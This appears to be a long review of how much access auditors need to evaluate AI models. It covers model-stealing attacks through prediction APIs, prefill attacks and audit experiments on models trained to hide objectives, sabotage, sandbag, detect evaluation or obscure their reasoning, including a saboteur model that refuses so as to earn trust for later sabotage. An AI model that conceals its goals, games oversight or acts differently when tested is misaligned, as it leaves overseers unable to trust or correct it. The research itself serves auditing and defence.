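The sufficiency argument assumes that the person has the right data as well as the model. ProPublica had only level 1 access to COMPAS, but it could measure error rates because it knew who had reoffended. Someone who could run COMPAS as often as they liked could not measure its error rates without knowing the outcomes.

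The pneumonia project is a harder case for Shen. The researchers could query their neural network without limit, but the contract that mattered was about asthmatic patients *without* intensive care, whom the records hardly covered. Queries could not have tested that contract, whereas a readable rule revealed the problem.

Shen recognises that when people can't get data from the intended use, or can't yet say precisely what they require, they have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence. For example, a model's test results at hospital A are weak evidence of how it will perform at hospital B. Shen also concedes that interpretability needs less data, works better with vague requirements and is particularly good at exposing faults. If people discover that an image model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they know without a test set that it will fail on sauce without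 spoons.

These are large concessions, because vague requirements and missing data are common in medicine and criminal justice. Shen's argument works best for services such as content moderation, where a platform has plenty of its own posts and can pay people to label them. Even there, "sufficient" means that a good enough test is possible in principle, and Shen says it can take enormous effort in practice.

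Shen's assumption that a model is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, also may not hold for a commercial service. The provider can replace the model behind the interface, and a customer who doesn't know the model's date may not realise that last month's test results are outdated. Some AI models can also detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

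Shen separates trust in a model from trust in the people who use it, and queries help much less with the second. For example, a provider trains a moderation model, but the platform using it may choose the score above which it deletes posts. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give better guidance on setting these thresholds and to be more open about their services' limitations. Without that, each company can fairly easily blame the other when the platform wrongly deletes a post.

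### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose a platform sends 3,000 harmless posts to a moderation service and the service flags none of them. The true rate of false alarms, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

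*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If the service flags none of 3,000 harmless test posts, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 3,000 tests would produce no flags only about 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects does not prove a drug harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Moderation has the same difficulty, because labellers who mistake a reclaimed slur for hate speech will count a false alarm as a success.

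Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the scale of use. A platform with a million harmless posts a day could still lose up to 1,000 of them daily. Supporting a limit of one in a million would require three million tests without an error, which would take about five weeks at one query per second. Someone would also have to label every post.

The limit is also much looser for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 60 of the 3,000 posts contained reclaimed slurs, the clean result supports a false alarm rate below 5% for those posts, not 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester who makes 3,000 posts by putting 100 names into 30 sentences may have run closer to 30 independent tests, which would give a limit of about 10%.

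Even a huge test describes only the mix of inputs that went into it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two careful testers each use 1,000 pictures:

| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

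Neither tester made a mistake. Either could have got 90.7% without another query by weighting the results for dogs and cats by their real proportions. Wiesbrock wants testers to describe the conditions of use (for a driverless train, things like weather, track and signals) and how often each occurs, then draw test cases in those proportions.

Testers can measure accuracy separately under each condition if they know the conditions and think to separate them. A moderation service's customers might include a gardening forum and a support group for gay teenagers, and an accuracy figure for one could be badly wrong for the other. The provider may not know what mix of messages either one receives. Testers also learn little from random sampling about people who hunt for failures, since someone who finds one wording that gets past the filter can use it every time.

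### How outputs give away a simple model

So far the model has stayed closed, and outsiders have learned only how it behaves. But enough outputs can reveal the model itself. Take the points score for rearrest, sold by a company that hides the card and returns only percentages. A buyer who knows the five yes-or-no questions can convert each percentage into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compare:

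| Person entered | Risk returned | Log odds | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, no arrests | 26.9% | −1 | The baseline |
| Aged 22, no arrests | 50.0% | 0 | Being 18 to 24 adds a point |
| Aged 45, no arrests | 11.9% | −2 | Being 40 or older subtracts a point |

Three more queries, for the three lines about arrests, complete the card. The company has sold its secret for the price of six predictions.

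Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this works for any logistic regression. Every query with a probability in the answer gives one linear equation:

*ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β*

The buyer chose the inputs *x* and knows *p*. The unknowns are the *d* weights and the constant *β*, so *d* + 1 equations are enough, provided that none of them follows from the others. Inputs chosen at random almost always meet this condition. The number of queries needed to copy the model does not depend on how much data it was trained on.

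In tests on ordinary datasets, the researchers needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. They also trained their own models on Amazon's commercial service and copied them through its interface. Copying one of these models took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes.

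Other models take more work to copy. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 94.3% of random inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.99%. Decision trees have no equation to solve, but each branch tends to return its own confidence value, which identifies the branch. An attacker can find where the tree splits by changing one feature at a time and watching for the confidence value to change.

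Returning only the label, such as "high risk", and hiding the probability makes a model harder to copy but doesn't always prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues made copies of several types of model that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when they could see the probabilities.

This makes it somewhat unclear what counts as black-box access. Tramèr and colleagues call the access black-box because they count the probabilities as part of the output, but someone who counts only the label would call it grey-box. In either case, a customer may be able to work out the weights, which would give her nearly everything that white-box access would. The researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS had less access than such a customer, because they could not run the model on a person of their choosing.

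A copied model can reveal information about the original's training data as well as its weights. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable pictures of all of them. This took about 41,000 queries, compared with an estimated 800,000 for reconstructing the faces directly through the interface.

### One layer of a language model

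Large language models are far too big to copy by solving equations in this way, but their outputs also reveal some information about them. Just before a language model picks its next word or word fragment (a *token*), it summarises the text so far as a list of *h* numbers. Its final layer multiplies that list by a matrix to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. The model's width, *h*, is usually a few thousand, whereas *l* can be around 100,000.

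As a result, the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured *h* by collecting scores for thousands of random prompts and counting how many of the lists were independent. With more work, the same lists also give the final layer's weights, up to a linear transformation that can't be determined from outputs alone.

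OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers boost the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers boosted four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, recorded their log probabilities alongside that of the token that was normally most likely, and subtracted the boost. They then repeated this for the next four.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which the researchers found for $1 and $2. Recovering the models' final layers cost $4 and $12. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked them not to publish the numbers. They estimated that recovering the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

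The researchers had warned the providers beforehand, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Possible defences include refusing to boost tokens and show probabilities in the same query, or adding noise to the scores. Hiding the probabilities altogether does not quite solve the problem, because an attacker can keep adjusting the boosts until a token just becomes the most likely one. Hiding them also deprives honest customers of useful information, including anyone studying how confident the model is in its answers.

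Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and saw no obvious way to recover the next. Knowing a model's width doesn't help explain why it gave a particular answer. A query interface therefore still hides nearly everything about a large language model, though it may hide almost nothing about a logistic regression.

### Classifying attackers by what they know

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give three classes:

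| Attack | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| **White-box** | Everything, including the training data and the model's architecture |
| **Grey-box** | Something in between, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data |
| **Black-box** | Little or nothing, though the attacker may be able to send queries |

NIST's colour labels for attackers do not quite match those for model access. A person who downloads an open-weight model whose training data remain private has white-box access to the model, but NIST would call her a grey-box attacker.

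NIST also lists what attackers can do separately from what they know. Query access is one of six capabilities, which also include control over the training data or the source code. This separation makes NIST's scheme more flexible than Shen's ladder, where each level normally includes the ones below. It can describe a former employee who remembers a fraud detector's design but can no longer query it, or a customer who can query it but knows nothing about the design.

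Vassilev and colleagues treat model extraction mainly as a step towards other attacks. A spammer who has copied a filter can test messages on the copy until one gets through, without alerting the filter's owner. But attackers don't always need a copy of the target. They can look for weaknesses by querying the target directly, or find an input that fools a different model and hope it fools the target too.

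The NIST report also says that exact extraction is impossible and that building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. This probably doesn't conflict with the logistic regression extracted for ten cents, because hardness results of this kind concern models in general, and a logistic regression is unusually easy to extract.

Providers can limit how many queries a customer sends or watch for suspicious patterns, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around both. Such measures could also hamper outside testing, because an auditor who sends a million strange inputs to a moderation service may look like someone trying to steal the model.

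## What auditors find with different kinds of access

A provider is less likely to mistake an auditor for a thief if they have agreed on the audit beforehand. The auditor can then also ask for more than queries, although developers often refuse. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly relied on black-box access, as far as was publicly known. Some auditors get even less access. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

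### What each kind of access makes possible

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. They also describe *de facto white-box access*, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights.

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks found by trial and error, attacks first developed on another model |
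| **Grey-box** | Attacks guided by output probabilities |
| **De facto white-box** | Attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| **White-box** | The same tests, plus the ability to copy the weights |
| **Outside-the-box** | Checks of training data and methods, and tests chosen to fill gaps in the developer's own |

An *attack* is an input designed to make the model fail, and *fine-tuning* is further training on new examples. Each of the first four rows includes the tests in the rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate because someone with all of a developer's documents but no way to run the model can't test it.

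Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough. One is that auditors have to guess which inputs to try. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, which an auditor is unlikely to find by chance. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure. This works very well for images. It is harder for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers have found workable approximations. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which outsiders could only query, came from running a white-box attack on an open model and trying the resulting text on the closed ones.

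An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble telling its parts apart. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later gets hold of the model without the filter. Even a model that declines without any filter may still be able to give the answer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test for such hidden abilities directly.

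They also argue that white-box access can help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. With only query access, the auditor can look for signs of this in the answers. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model is probably not adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, although it depends on the auditor having tried good enough classifiers. A successful classifier would show much less, because activations can carry information that has no effect on the model's answers.

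Outside-the-box access lets an auditor read the developer's records and internal test reports. If the records show that the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to test for first. The test reports show how the developer responded to problems. This matters for accountability because it helps the auditor distinguish a fault that nobody noticed from one that managers decided to ignore.

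Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and having the developer run those tests on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, under confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. On-site audits therefore look feasible, but giving remote auditors flexible access without letting them reconstruct the model was still an open research problem in 2024.

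In 2021, while lobbying the EU on its planned AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google was probably right that source code reveals little about a trained model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, but that is not a reason to deny auditors the weights, the training data or internal test results.

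### How much access to ask for

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a finer scale of seven levels that Koshiyama and colleagues proposed. At the lowest level, process access, an auditor can observe a system only indirectly and has to reverse-engineer its behaviour. The auditors of an algorithm at AMS, Austria's public employment service, had only process access. At the highest level, white-box access, the auditor receives the details of the model.

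Seven levels allow more precise comparisons between audits, but a single scale can't easily rank outside-the-box access. It isn't obvious whether an auditor who has a developer's complete training records but can't run the model has more access than one who can run the model but has no records. *Addressing the regulatory gap* also warns against relying on documents alone. They can show only whether a developer followed a process, and nobody can verify them without some other kind of access.

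In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) also compare four kinds of access, and conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. An auditor who queries a system can attribute the results to that system with certainty, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, a model's training data may look biased even if the finished model treats people equally. The same queries also work on any type of model, and continue to work if the developer changes the training method. They cost less than deeper inspection, so auditors can repeat them often.

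Cen and Alur don't think queries are always sufficient. An auditor can learn little from a trained model about how its developer worked. A hiring model might pass every test for bias because its developers took great care or because they were lucky, and its outputs would be the same in both cases. Queries can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not give a rejected applicant the evidence she needs to take legal action.

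To decide how much further access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the model complies with the law, and asks what evidence would overturn it. Suppose the moderation service, which may flag at most 2% of harmless posts, flags 18 out of 1,000. This is 1.8%, but a service with a true rate of exactly 2% would flag 18 or fewer about 38% of the time. If the law presumes that the service complies, it passes. If the provider has to prove compliance at the usual 5% level, it fails, because it would need 12 flags or fewer. The access and data are the same in both cases, so lawmakers also have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

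Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur mainly about how much access an audit should start with. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever a high level of scrutiny is needed, while Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Both groups argue from the properties of the methods, and neither reports an audit in which several teams examined the same model with different access.

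### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective that its users would not want, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even when chocolate was inappropriate. Another was penalizing answers that recommended seeing a doctor.

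They then trained Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. In the first, they used computer-generated documents that presented the errors as real, including articles about a fictional Oxford study. In the second, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and left out the other five.

The trained model also exploited the other five errors and responded to new ones it had never encountered in training. When a prompt included a news article claiming that reward models score code blocks highly, the model sometimes put its answer to an unrelated question in a code block. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

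The four teams knew nothing about the model's training. They had about a day to explore the model freely and up to two more to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. The hours in the table are the total time a team's members spent before discovering the fictional documents.

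| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| **2** | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
| **3** | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| **4** | Queries only | Failed | More than 70 |

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activations into thousands or millions of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the training texts that activate it most strongly.

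A single researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. After looking at almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to the fictional documents about errors in reward models. Team 2 found a similar feature by a longer route, starting from the odd behaviours its members had noticed in conversation.

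Team 3 used a *prefill attack*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team started the answer with what looked like private notes, ending with "I should remember not to mention". Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents by luck. The model that had written the documents reused an invented name, Carlos Mendoza, for different people, and a search for that name turned up one of the documents.

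Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It sometimes came close, as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and got an average of 8.5. But without the training data, its members couldn't rule out that the developers had simply trained the model to do each odd thing they saw.

### Weights or training data?

The results seem to favour white-box access when the teams are grouped by the access they had. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so grouping the teams by what they used gives a different comparison.

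| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Examined the internals** | Teams 1 and 2 succeeded | No team |
| **Only queried the model** | Team 3 succeeded | Team 4 failed |

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the fictional documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main training corpus. They succeeded largely because they had what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

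Marks and colleagues tested how far a search of the training data could have replaced the sparse autoencoder. They used a small, freely available model to find training texts similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1's researcher had used. One of the fictional documents ranked 20th in the results. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's quick success is weak evidence for the value of seeing inside that model.

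However, reading the model's internals sometimes worked where searching the training data failed. When the researchers searched for examples of the odd behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, they usually didn't find the relevant documents. The sparse autoencoder often linked such conversations to a feature about reward model errors. But this method also depends on the training data, because the teams used it to train their autoencoders and interpret the features. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can help auditors in principle, and that it would take more blind experiments to know whether they do in practice.

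Unfortunately, the experiment did not test auditors who had the model's weights but not its training data, which is the access many outsiders have. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it included fictional documents that stated outright what the model had learned to exploit. An objective that arises by accident might not appear anywhere in a developer's data.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was always going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without training data. Team 4 also differed from the others in that its members came from outside Anthropic, and the teams varied in size and experience.

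Team 4 failed even though queries alone were sufficient in Shen's sense. When asked directly about the Oxford study, the model describes it and can then list all 52 errors, but the team spent more than 70 hours without finding the right question. An audit report containing only "no hidden objective found" would be hard to interpret without knowing what access the auditors had and what they tried. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose both.

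### Do tools that read internals beat good questions?

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that anyone could test auditing methods on it. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger test, *AuditBench*, for which they built 56 models with hidden behaviours and replaced the human teams with an automated investigator.

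Most of the results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The weaker method showed the model examples of answers that didn't reveal its behaviour, and the stronger one also penalized confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment training produced 56 models.

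The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
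| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With "user turns", the target writes the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. With "text completion", it continues plain text outside the chat format. The helper, a second model that writes many varied prompts for the target, made a large difference because the investigator used these methods badly by itself. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could use text completion directly, it never did.

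Well-designed questioning clearly worked better than tools that read or changed the models' internals. The internal tools did best on models trained from documents with the weaker concealment training, where five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger concealment training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points.

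One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find this. But when the model wrote the user's turns, it generated users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work for different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

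Internal tools sometimes found useful evidence that the investigator wasted. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the investigator spent its time on those.

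AuditBench partly covers a case that Marks and colleagues did not test, in which the investigator could use the internals but had no training data. Its sparse autoencoder came from a research company that had built it for the ordinary version of Llama, whereas the human teams trained theirs on the data that contained the secret, which may be one reason the tool helped the human teams more. The investigator was also a fairly small model with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to use their tools more effectively.

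The results are therefore compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that more access allows more scrutiny, because an auditor with white-box access can always ignore the internals and query the model instead. But an auditor with little time can do worse by spending it on a noisy interpretability tool, so white-box access doesn't necessarily make an audit more thorough.

The winning methods are also "black-box" only in a loose sense. They require an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer, send text without the chat format, or have the model write the user's messages. A customer with an ordinary chat window can send inputs and observe outputs but can't do any of these. Two auditors who both report black-box access may therefore have had quite different chances of finding the same fault.

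None of the methods worked well on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are probably the most relevant to anyone worried about deliberate concealment.

### Evidence on the other side

Internal tools did better in other experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one by Minder and colleagues, in which an automated auditor compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than auditors who only prompted the model. The comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which the developer normally has but an outsider may not. In a separate game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough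 to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

The way researchers build their test models may also affect which tools perform best. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours in *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), and found that planting a behaviour often damaged a model's other abilities. In one collection, they studied 19 models with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. The tool tended to reveal more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A useful tool could therefore perform poorly in a test because the model was damaged.

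Damage can also affect questioning. One group of models in the other collection had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when an auditor asked for an explanation. The two collections did not include AuditBench, so it is unclear how much its ranking of tools would change with better test models. With only 19 models, the correlation is suggestive at best, but it is a good reason not to treat AuditBench's results on reading internals as conclusive.

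Questioning has also worked under more realistic conditions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

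The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising single conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide the sabotage. The auditors also had examples of Anthropic's own work, which few outsiders would have. The sabotage mostly affected that work, and the researchers say that without the examples, the sabotaging models would be hard to distinguish from the harmless ones. Some unrelated coding tasks also exposed them, so an outsider might have caught them, but probably not as easily.

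### Written reasoning as a kind of access

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors can read this text, often called a chain of thought, without special tools. Reading it is in practice a form of grey-box access, because the text reveals something about how the model reached its answer and the developer can choose not to show it.

One of the sabotage tests shows why auditors want access to a model's written reasoning. In the test scenario, an employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorization. The model checked the rules and refused, as a trustworthy model would. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might build trust and lead to more freedom for sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted the test as a pass.

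*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a model's written reasoning has also helped people detect *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended. This reasoning can reveal whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, which would be hard to establish from queries alone.

A model's written reasoning is much stronger evidence when it reveals a problem than when it looks clean, since the text may leave out what actually determined the answer. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that when a language model is asked to explain a decision afterwards, its explanation tends not to match its actual reasoning.

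A model could also adjust its written reasoning for readers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at this, which makes their written reasoning more credible. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

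Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even if nobody intends it to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Penalizing long reasoning can have a similar effect, even though developers may do it simply to reduce costs. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track a series of coin flips. When the researchers added this penalty, the model switched to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence.

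An auditor can't reliably tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether training discouraged the model from mentioning cheating. Reasoning that never mentions cheating could also come from a model that doesn't cheat. To distinguish these cases, the auditor would need to know what the developer rewarded and penalized during training, and would want to compare the reasoning with what the model did.

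## Open-weight language models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights alone don't show what its developer rewarded in training. Developers vary in how much else they publish, from very little to nearly everything used to produce the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, belongs to the first group. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Moonshot published a technical report and some infrastructure code with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot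 AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But NVIDIA notes that K3's model card does not disclose the datasets used in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training.

Olmo 3 comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and training logs. Ai2 also releases *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. According to the report, Ai2 updated the larger models in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the newest members of the family, five small models released on 30 November 2026. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 checkpoints.

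| What an outsider might want to check | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves on a new test | Yes | Yes |
| How its activations change with the input | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes |
| What it can do after fine-tuning | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes |
| Whether it trained on a particular document | No | Yes |
| When in training an ability appeared | No | Yes |
| Whether the developer's account of training is accurate | Mostly no | Mostly yes |

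### Checking a claim about training

Moonshot's claim about its training data shows what is missing from the Kimi column. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older K3. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth.

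Outsiders can give the released model a similar test, or fine-tune it to see how easily the lost skill comes back. But they can't confirm the 9.5-point difference, because it depends on Moonshot's in-house test and an unreleased version of the model. They also can't search the training data for cyberattack material that Moonshot missed.

Olmo 3 allowed two Georgia Tech researchers, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, to trace a model's social reasoning (the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions) back to its training data, as described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. The training data contain about 1.26 billion documents, so the researchers sampled 5.68 million from 576 categories and added up the estimates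 for each category.

Answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support conversations and similar writing. Answers on three other benchmarks, including one on social science, drew more on technical documents and science writing. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category, its social reasoning score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. The unlearning test matters because influence functions only give estimates, and the sample covered less than half a percent of the documents.

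Checkpoints saved during training let researchers study how a model learns. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which skills emerge, using about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models. All nine come from projects that publish their checkpoints, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 200 times that size, so findings about how these smaller models learn may not apply to it.

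### Classifications of openness

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranges releases in six levels:

1. *Fully closed*: only the developer can use the system.
2. *Gradual or staged*: the developer releases it in steps.
3. *Hosted*: people use it through the developer's website or app.
4. *Cloud or API*: people can build on it through an interface.
5. *Downloadable*: people can run it on their own computers.
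6. *Fully open*: the training data and other components are public too.

On Solaiman's scale of release, Kimi K3.1 Pro is downloadable and Olmo 3 is fully open. Solaiman mainly argues that more open releases are easier to audit but give the developer less control over misuse. The second level, staged release, doesn't fit well with the others because it describes the timing of a release rather than how open it is. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version, but by the end anyone could download the whole model.

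Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that people may be unable to use what a developer releases. They consider the resources and technical skill needed to use a component, and how useful it is to the people who want it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, or the memory of 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. A university group without such hardware can't make practical use of its white-box access. The smaller Olmo 3 models, by contrast, can run on a laptop.

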